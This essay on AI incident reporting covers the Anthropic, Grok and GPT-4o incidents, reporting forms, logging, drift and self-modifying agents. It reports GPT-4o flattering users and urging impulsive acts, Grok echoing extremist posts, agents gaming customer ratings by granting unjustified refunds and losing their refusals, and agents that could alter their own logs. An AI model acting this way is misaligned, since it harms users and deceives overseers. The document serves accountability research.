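Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why its Claude models had given worse answers for several weeks, including in August. It attributes the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

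| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix released September 4; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by September 16, but not yet on Amazon's |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3; later reversed for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

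The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) At first, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The error was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

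A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer, so someone who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.

The compiler bug was in the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic's models computed token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. In the 16-bit format, 0.3010 and 0.3015 round to the same value, so calculations at different precisions can give different results for which token is most likely. As a result, the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it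 exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together). Whether a user got a bad answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service.

Anthropic took weeks to find these faults for several reasons. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Perhaps most importantly, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody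 immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

Repeating a failed request would often not have reproduced the failure. At the original rate of 0.8%, an engineer who sent 100 independent requests had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server, and would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of reaching one. A log entry showing which server handled the original request would have shown immediately whether it had gone to a wrong one.

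The postmortem describes poor answers and no injuries, so these faults may not have caused any incidents. But a hospital that relied on Claude during those weeks could have had one, and a report naming only "Sonnet 4" would have led investigators to suspect the weights. Anthropic also took time to establish which models were affected. It added Opus 3 to the list in its running public log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12, ten minutes before announcing that it had found and mitigated every root cause. A reporting form has to allow such corrections. Dates can also be uncertain, even in a careful account. The postmortem dates the change behind the compiler bug to August 25 in one passage and August 26 in another.

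### Grok's instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks from its public account. A few days later xAI apologised and said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored outdated instructions. These included instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts. xAI disabled the account's replies about 16 hours after the update. Its engineers said they found the responsible lines by removing instructions and comparing the results.

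If this is right, the model version would have been the least informative item in an incident report, because it was the same before and after the update.

xAI already published Grok's instructions, but the published file evidently wasn't an accurate record of what Grok received that day. Outdated code had added text that nobody meant to use. The lesson for record-keeping is to save the complete text that reached the model, because the file that engineers believe is in use may be a different one.

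The published file also complicates xAI's explanation. It had recently included an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted that line during the scandal. Outsiders could therefore suspect a deliberate change as well as an accidental one. They would have needed the old weights and both sets of instructions to check, and only xAI had those.

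### What the reporting forms cover

None of the main reporting forms would reliably have captured the cause of either company's problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the forms of the European Commission, the OECD and CSET and proposes one of its own. It attributes the differences between the forms to a lack of consensus about what reports are for. A report that flags an event for investigation needs only enough detail to identify the system, while one meant to explain the event needs far more.

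*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, including a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. The table adds the crash form of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Form | Identifying the system | Describing the configuration | Weak point for the triage assistant |
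|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk systems (draft) | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause | The vendor may not count its instructions as software |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | The model involved | Inputs and failed safeguards, as part of the root-cause analysis | Covers the model's developer, which may know little about the vendor's product |
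| OECD | Name and version; developer or deployer (all optional) | Level of autonomy, interaction between AI systems, links to the model or its training data, steps to reproduce (all optional) | A complete report need not name the assistant |
| CSET | Technical data, including system cards, model cards and datasheets | Whatever those documents contain | They describe the system in general, not on the night |
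| NHTSA, 2021 form | Vehicle identification number, make, model and year; system, hardware and software versions | Whether the automation was on, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions | Designed for cars |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Model name and version (mandatory), release date | Free text on autonomy and external tools; separate fields for safeguards and interaction with other systems (all optional) | Nowhere to enter the vendor's own product and release |

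The OECD made only seven of its 29 items mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version are optional. This makes sense for a framework meant to let anyone report, since a patient's family is unlikely to know a version number. But Perset and colleagues invite authorities to make more items mandatory, and a regulator that copies the OECD's list should at least require developers and deployers to identify the system, which they should be able to do.

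The Commission's fields for serial and batch numbers suit physical machines. Sidhu and colleagues cite the template for general-purpose models as their source for these fields, but a language model has no serial number, so the fields look like the ones for high-risk products.

NHTSA's form is the most precise about versions. In June 2021 the agency ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. For driver assistance, the system only had to have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, without proof that it was to blame. The form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions, and a reporter could mark each as unknown. Separate version fields would have helped with Anthropic's faults, which depended on the hardware and serving software. They would have helped less with Grok, unless xAI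 had given Grok's instructions a version number.

The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose has the opposite problem from the OECD's. It requires the model version, even from users and third parties. Sidhu and colleagues argue that reporters should mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown, but their form provides boxes for this only beside dates and numbers of people affected. A nurse who doesn't know the version would have to guess or enter the assistant's name. It would be better to ask the nurse for the ward and the time, which the vendor can use to look up the version.

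They also note that the Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so it could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own form defines it as the return to normal functioning. That definition is still ambiguous when several companies sell the same model. The fix for Anthropic's routing error, for example, had one release date, a later completion date on two platforms and no completion date yet on a third.

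### A sample record

A fuller record for the chest pain case might look like the one below, in which all details are invented. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

| Item | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Time of rating | March 14, 23:42:07 | Known |
| Product | Triage assistant, release 5.3 | Known |
| Model version | Dated version from January 20 | Known |
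| Instructions | Revision 118, fingerprint 9f3c71, in use since March 11 | Known |
| Tools | Patient-record lookup; timed out after five seconds | Known |
| Retrieved data | Chest pain guideline, previous edition | Known |
| Memory | None between patients | Known |
| Safety filters | Vendor's filter on, no alert; developer's filter unclear | Partly known |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Known |
| Serving software and hardware | Request number sent to the model's developer | Unknown so far |
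| Input and answer | Sealed copy of the full text sent to the model and its reply | Known |
| Recent changes | Vendor shortened the instructions on March 11 | Known |
| Staff decision | Nurse accepted "low urgency" at 23:43 | Known |

This record gives investigators at least three possible causes of the assistant's wrong rating: the failed lookup, the old guideline and the shortened instructions. They could restore each in turn and see whether the ratings change. The vendor doesn't know which server handled the request, but the developer can use the request number to find it. "Unknown so far" is accurate for now, and a later report can replace it.

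### Logs of chatbots and agents

Most of these entries are available only if software saved them at the time. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, warned in a presentation that its customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. It concluded that evidence nobody collected before an incident "does not exist".

Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging a chatbot's inputs, outputs, model version identifiers, configuration parameters and technical data about each run. Their own reporting form requires much less, which is sensible because a company can keep far more than it sends to a regulator. Storage is rarely an obstacle. If an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and each record takes up 20 kilobytes, six months of records take up less than a gigabyte.

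An agent needs a longer record because its final answer may reveal little about the steps it took. In the visa applications case, Hoefer reports that the model turned to the real form when the practice form failed to load. A log of only the task and the completed form might have made the run look like a success. The log also needed to include the failed page load, the addresses the model visited, and the time it pressed submit.

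An agent's log should contain each tool call with its exact arguments, each result, messages between agents, and any human approval. The results matter because they may contain a prompt injection. The log should also contain the instructions and permissions in force at the time, because without them nobody can tell whether an action was a control incident. Each agent should have its own account, because an agent that works under a nurse's login will appear in the hospital's records as the nurse.

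Memory is a particular weakness of agent records. Sidhu and colleagues, citing a 2026 survey by Wang and others, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, write that existing memory systems may not support tracing and investigation well enough. For example, an agent might read a false statement on a web page in May, save a summary to its memory, and act on the summary in July. A log of the July session would show the summary but not where it came from. Investigators could trace the error only if each memory entry had a link to its source and a history of edits.

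An agent that can tamper with its own computer may be able to alter its own log. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which could give investigators a second record outside the agent's reach. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that the operator discards the machines after a task. Discarding them limits what a misbehaving agent can leave behind, but it destroys evidence unless the operator first copies the logs elsewhere.

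Logs of individual sessions are not enough, because they don't show what changed between a good answer and a bad one. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want a time-stamped history of model updates, fine-tuning, changes to safety filters and tool access, and approvals for release. Anthropic's experience suggests adding the share of traffic that each change affects, so that engineers can match a rise in complaints with a change that reached the same users. (Planned updates raise further questions, such as whether an old report still applies to the new version.)

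Sometimes there is no session log to consult, such as when a deepfake of unknown origin appears online. Some developers embed watermarks in their models' output, but a watermark that identifies the developer may not identify the version.

### Protecting and keeping the evidence

The company that keeps the logs is often the one they could harm most. Access controls help, but they don't stop the people in charge of access from altering entries. A hash chain is a stronger safeguard. The software computes a fingerprint of each log entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one built into entry 41, and the mismatch continues to the end of the log.

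*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that uses this method for AI agents. The vendor runs the log but can't edit it, and the customer can verify it. In general, a hash chain works only if someone other than the vendor holds a recent fingerprint, because a vendor with sole control could rebuild the whole chain. Even then, it makes only some forms of falsification detectable, and it can't reveal events that the software never logged.

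Staff can destroy evidence after an incident by trying to fix the problem, for example by restarting a server or correcting the instructions. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends securing the logs, recording the versions involved, restricting access and documenting the full sequence of prompts and outputs "before allowing a preferred explanation to harden into the official account". After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the EU AI Act requires the developer to tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Preserving evidence shouldn't stop a hospital from switching off a dangerous assistant. The vendor can save a copy of the configuration first, which usually takes much less time than finding the fault.

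Retention periods vary widely. Under the AI Act, developers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The EU has postponed this rule. The Act also leaves the contents of most logs fairly open, so a vendor might comply without saving its instructions. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers of general-purpose models keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA included retaining evidence in the fifth of their ten practices, and Hoefer notes that they want logs to resist tampering. But the guidance is voluntary, so developers decide how long to keep their logs.

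Six months is probably enough for the chest pain case, where the hospital knew of the injury the same night, but it is much too short for the hiring tool. If someone noticed the gap in interview rates after eighteen months, a vendor that kept only the legal minimum would have deleted the first year of evidence, including the period when the rankings were still fair.

### Privacy and trade secrets

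Logging everything and keeping it for years would help investigators but threaten privacy, because the logs of a triage assistant are medical records and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its investigation in 2025. They limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic responded by promising better tools for investigating submitted feedback and asking users to submit more, rather than by loosening the rules.

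That compromise is reasonable for a programming tool, whose users notice bad answers and can choose to share them, but it works less well for triage. The man in the waiting room never saw the assistant's answer, and the nurse can't consent on his behalf to sending his symptoms to a software company.

Sidhu and colleagues propose collecting only what is necessary, avoiding sensitive data such as health information unless it is essential, and replacing names with codes or combining records where feasible. They acknowledge that this can remove details investigators need. They also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, so these steps may not fully protect people. For the triage assistant, health data are essential because nobody can judge a rating without knowing the symptoms.

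A better compromise treats the two halves of the record differently. The technical half (version, revision of the instructions, server, settings, filter results and time) contains little about the patient, so a company could keep it for several years. The nurse's note and the assistant's answer could stay in a sealed store with a shorter limit, which the hospital extends if someone reports a problem. Staff would have to state a reason for opening a record, and the system would log each opening. The technical half alone would probably have exposed Anthropic's routing error, by showing that many complaints came from sessions on the same group of servers. The technical half wouldn't be enough for a failure that depends on what the patient said, and the sealed half might be deleted before anyone noticed a failure that emerged slowly. The hiring tool's vendor would therefore need to keep the applicants'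 ages and rankings longer, perhaps without their names.

Trade secrecy is easier to deal with than privacy, because a regulator can see a secret without the public seeing it. Under NHTSA's order, manufacturers could claim confidentiality for the system's version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and Tesla did so widely. NHTSA could still compare software releases, but researchers and car buyers couldn't, even though a version number reveals very little about how a system works. A better rule would protect the text of a company's instructions and the details of its filters, but require version numbers to be published by default.

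The triage vendor could also put the fingerprint of its instructions in a public report and keep the text confidential. If the vendor had kept a copy and investigators later obtained it, they could use the fingerprint to check that it was the text in use on the night. Other hospitals could compare the fingerprint with their own to find out whether they were running the same instructions, without anyone reading them. But changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, so a hospital with almost identical instructions would get no warning.

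## Reporting on systems that change after release

A fingerprint can show which instructions the triage assistant was using on one night in March. By June the assistant may run on a different model and be used with different patients, so a hospital reading the report can't tell whether it still applies. These changes also make it harder to say where an incident starts and stops, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Another is whether a failure that recurs, or appears in many deployments of one model, counts as one incident or many.

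How to report an incident in a system that has changed since release depends on what changed. A developer can replace the model. The surroundings can change while the model stays fixed, which engineers call drift. A system can update its own weights from experience during use, which is a form of continual learning. An agent can also keep the same weights but store memories that alter its behavior.

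| Change | Start of the incident | End of the incident | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | The day the new version reaches each user | The day each user gets a sound version | Differences between the two versions |
| Drift | Often no particular day, only a date when errors passed some chosen level | When someone retrains or restricts the system, or the surroundings change back | Patients, equipment and working habits |
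| The system learns from use | Between the last saved copy that worked properly and the first known failure | When the operator restores a sound copy and corrects the learning process | The data the system learned from, and the rule that turned them into updates |
| An agent's memory | When the agent first acts on a harmful memory, perhaps long after saving it | When the operator removes the memory and anything the agent derived from it | The memory, its source, and the feedback that reinforced it |

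A form with a single box for the start date works only when one model has replaced another, and even then users may get the update on different days. In other cases, the accurate entry is often an interval, such as "between May 3, when the system passed a test, and May 20, the date of the first known failure".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. It finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

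By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

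An incident report could therefore give April 24 or 25 as the start, and April 27, 28 or 29 as the end. The choice matters to anyone investigating a complaint. Someone who complained on Monday morning was probably using the faulty weights with the corrected instructions, a combination that existed for only a day or two. The model name on the screen didn't identify the version, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 without renaming it.

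OpenAI tested the update before release, and its standard sets of test questions gave generally good results, including the ones about behaviour. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone justified holding back the update, and released it because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

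The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, and this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. The trial also relied on these kinds of ratings, along with preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a trial that uses the same kind of rating.

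OpenAI's early assessment was that new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial separately, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A change log that listed only the separate tests would have shown every change passing. The log also needs an entry for the combined update, with the testers' objections beside the scores.

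It is unclear whether this was an incident under a harm-based definition. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health, but its longer account doesn't identify anyone the update harmed. Such harm would be hard to find, because a person who quit a job after a chatbot encouraged the idea might never think to report the chatbot.

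Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. A change in personality can be harder for users to notice than an outage. OpenAI had not announced this update, which it expected to be subtle, and admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. It promised to explain even subtle updates in future and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. Announcements help incident reporting because users who know when a model changed can mention it in their complaints.

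### Measuring drift

OpenAI could undo its update because it had kept the old version, but drift can't be undone this way because nobody has changed the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of people or cases changes. For example, the triage assistant might be used for more elderly patients after a retirement home opens nearby. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. If a new virus spreads, a cough and mild fever that used to be routine might need urgent attention.

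A common measure of the first kind is the population stability index. An analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's old share, e, with its new share, a. The index is the sum over all categories of (a − e) ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive if a share rises and negative if it falls, so their product is positive either way, and a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another.

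Suppose the shares of the triage assistant's patients in three age groups change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

| Age group | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 and over | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063. By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this hospital would probably do nothing.

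But the index doesn't measure errors. Suppose the assistant rates 1% of patients under 40 too low, 2% of the middle group and 6% of the oldest. The change in the mix raises its overall error rate from 2.3% to 2.8%, or one more wrong rating a day in a department that sees 200 patients daily. If the error rates were 6% for the youngest group, 2% for the middle and 1% for the oldest, the same change would lower the overall rate from 3.8% to 3.3%, but the index would be 0.063 in both cases.

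The index also depends on how the analyst draws the categories. Merging the two older groups lowers it to about 0.04. The index can also miss concept drift entirely. If the new virus reaches every age group equally, the shares stay the same and the index is zero, no matter how many patients the assistant underrates.

Analysts can apply the same formula to a system's decisions as well as its inputs. For the hiring tool, the share of older applicants who got an interview fell by a quarter, from 12% to 9%. Yet comparing the shares invited and not invited gives an index of about 0.01, a tenth of the level that usually prompts a closer look.

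A high index is therefore a good reason to check the error rate in each group, but a low index is not a good reason to skip this check. An incident report that cites the index should state the categories and the two periods compared, and list the date the index crossed a threshold separately from the date of the first known harm.

### Reports on AI medical devices

Medical devices offer the best test so far of how an established reporting system handles products that change after release. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports in the FDA's device report database, linked to 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found that these reports lacked basic information more often than reports on devices in general.

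| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts behind the 73% figure, 610 of 943 reports, actually come to 65%, which is still well above 43%.)

The location and date of an incident matter more for an AI device than for most others, because a model that works in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. Without them, nobody can check whether a cluster of errors coincided with a change in the local population or a software update.

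The categories also fitted the events poorly. Reporters had to classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% were malfunctions. Both deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, but nothing in either report suggested that the monitor was to blame. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart was wrongly negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

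Babic and colleagues mainly argue that many failures of AI devices can't be seen in any single case. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may still be working properly, since it also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, even though no individual report would show it. Drift can't be seen in a single case either, and the FDA's system has no way to report it, because a change in the patient population isn't an adverse event. Neither is doctors quietly ignoring a product because it doesn't help them.

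Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on any significant change to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. The same report could include how the device performs for different groups and whether it gives similar patients similar results. This would work much better for drift than waiting for an injury. But it relies on the manufacturer noticing the change, and Babic and colleagues accept that some changes will be missed.

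The argument is stronger than the statistics behind it. Two products, the glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. The comparison of missing data is largely between two companies' reports and everyone else's, and the differences may have more to do with home glucose monitors than with AI. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown gives the top four product types 82%. The reports they describe mostly concern ordinary faults and user errors, such as an expired test strip. This fits their view that the system misses the failures peculiar to AI, but it would also fit if such failures were rare.

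A follow-up study provides some evidence that the system misses many problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They searched for problems with each device in the FDA's database and in safety notices that manufacturers published in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no problems in either source.

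Of the 18 devices with at least one report coded as containing insufficient information, nine had been recalled, compared with fewer than one in twenty devices overall. After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that such devices faced about three times the usual risk of recall at any given time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 12.9. The analysis also didn't establish that the reports came before the recalls, so it can't show that they gave a warning. And 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, so some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. Still, a regulator could reasonably follow up incomplete reports on AI devices first instead of setting them aside.

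### Systems that learn and agents that remember

Most of the devices in these studies changed only when a manufacturer changed them, but some newer agents modify themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how self-modification affects safety. Their results suggest that different kinds of self-modification leave different traces for an investigator.

In one experiment, models trained themselves for 200 steps by inventing and solving coding problems. Shao and colleagues measured the models' safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline. No single step was responsible, and safety fell even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An incident report on such a system could name self-training as a cause, but any exact start date would be arbitrary.

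Memory can make a system's behavior change much more abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversations between customers and a service agent that remembered past cases, and gave the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund that a customer had no good reason to request, and had received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. An investigator could therefore identify the event that caused the change and date it to within ten rounds. But this was one simulation with ten questions per test, so it shows that a sudden collapse is possible, not how common it is.

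A larger test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a Chinese open-weight model. After the agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saving what it had learned as written strategies, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its weights did not change, so the model version alone would not have distinguished the safer agent from the less safe one.

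In a third test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They gave seven leading models of 2025 a history of actions that had earned good feedback, followed by a new request for which those actions were wrong. In one case, an agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Because the memories were handwritten, the test doesn't measure how often agents acquire bad habits by themselves, and newer models may resist such memories better. But the absence of this behaviour in models without a memory is good evidence that the memories caused it.

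That contrast also suggests that deleting the memory might end such an incident at once, while restoring an earlier version of the weights would achieve nothing. Milder remedies worked only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, so a report that gave the day of that instruction as the end of the incident would be wrong.

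Agents can also write their own tools and reorganise their own work. In tests of eight models, agents that created a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Another system learned to make three attempts at each coding task and combine the results. After this seemingly harmless change, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because it tended to select the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous one.

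The operator of an agent that changes after release should save dated copies of its memory, tools and working procedures, and test it with the same safety questions at regular intervals. The interval between tests limits how precisely anyone can date a failure. Weekly tests would narrow the start of a problem to a single week, even if nobody noticed any harm for months.

Memory also affects whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many. Two hospitals might start with identical agents, but after six months the agents will have different memories, and one may have picked up a habit the other lacks. It seems best to count a failure at each hospital separately and link the reports if the failures share a cause, such as a flaw in how the product stores memories. If a faulty update reaches every hospital at once, a single report listing the affected hospitals makes more sense.

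### Change plans and substantial modifications

Regulators already have ways to track changing products, but they designed them to control changes, not to explain incidents. In the United States, a manufacturer can get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 reissue keeps this structure.

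One of the FDA's examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms and release it without a new application, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before advertising this, because the plan didn't include it. Departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell.

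The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparison with the original guards against slow decline. If ten updates in a row each lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, each drop would look small, but accuracy would have fallen by five points in total. A plan can also cover changes that software makes automatically, or that differ from one hospital to another, so it could in principle cover continual learning. The FDA suggests limiting how much automatic updates can change the software.

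Such a plan contains much of what an incident investigator would want. A new version of a device generally needs a new identifier, so a report that includes it can be matched to a particular entry in the manufacturer's records. In an appendix to its guidance, the FDA also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how they will track adverse events for different updates, how they will track misdiagnoses too minor to count as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. But the guidance is not binding, and a plan covers only the changes its manufacturer expects to make.

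The EU AI Act instead addresses the same problem after a change has been made, by requiring a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) if the change was a substantial modification. A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the developer specified in advance don't count. Some commercial advice omits this exception. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, for example, lists retraining on new data among its examples of substantial modifications without mentioning that the developer may have planned it.

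An organisation that substantially modifies another developer's high-risk system may take on that developer's duties, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out. A hospital that retrained the triage assistant on its own records could therefore become responsible for reporting serious incidents. A significant design change also ends the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, as Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes, so a company may need a record of its changes to claim the exemption.

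It is still unclear which changes count as substantial. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

A company could use the records that both regimes call for to build a log linking changes to incidents, though neither regime requires one. If the triage assistant fell under both, part of its log might look like the following invented example.

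| Date | Change | Under the US plan | Under the EU test | Reports linked by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Vendor adopts the model version of January 20 | Planned; passed both comparisons | Planned, so not substantial | None |
| March 11 | Vendor shortens the instructions | Not in the plan; vendor judged it too minor for a new application | Vendor judged that it didn't affect compliance | Chest pain case, March 14 |
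| March 17 | Vendor restores the old instructions | Return to an authorised version | Not substantial | None |
| May 1 | Patients aged 65 and over reach 30% of the total, up from 20% | No entry needed, since the device is the same | No entry needed, for the same reason | Two low ratings under review |

The log records a serious case three days after the instructions were shortened, a change that the vendor had judged minor. The shorter instructions may have caused the wrong rating, but the failed record lookup or the outdated guideline could also be the cause. A regulator could ask to see the vendor's reasoning and, if it was poor, require stricter testing of similar changes. The entry for May 1 matters because neither regime treats a change in the patients as a change in the product. Without that entry, someone investigating the two low ratings would search the vendor's software updates,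 even though the change in patients might have caused them.

Vendors would have a reason to leave the last column blank, because linking an incident to a change could look like an admission that the change was substantial. It would be safer to have software fill the column, listing for each report every change at that hospital in the previous 90 days, whether or not anyone thought it relevant. The entry would then record only that the incident came after the changes, which is much easier for a company to agree to than a statement about the cause.

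## Detecting scattered failures and measuring their rate

A log that links reports to recent changes helps only if someone files a report. In the chest pain case, the failure was obvious because the man had a heart attack in the waiting room. Many AI failures are less obvious, and people have to look for them.

### Why many failures raise no alarm

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or returns an error code, and a monitoring program can count these errors. A language model that gets something wrong usually still returns a well-formed answer on time. If a model mistakenly rates a patient "low urgency", a monitor that checks only whether the service responds will count that answer as a success.

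Thinly spread harm, like the hiring tool's, is even harder to notice. An employer could compare interview rates by age, but in a small sample a difference between 12% and 9% could easily be chance. By the standard formula, an employer would need about 1,600 applicants in each age group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A warehouse with 300 applicants a year would probably never find it. The vendor could find it by pooling its customers' data, if it had the applicants' ages.

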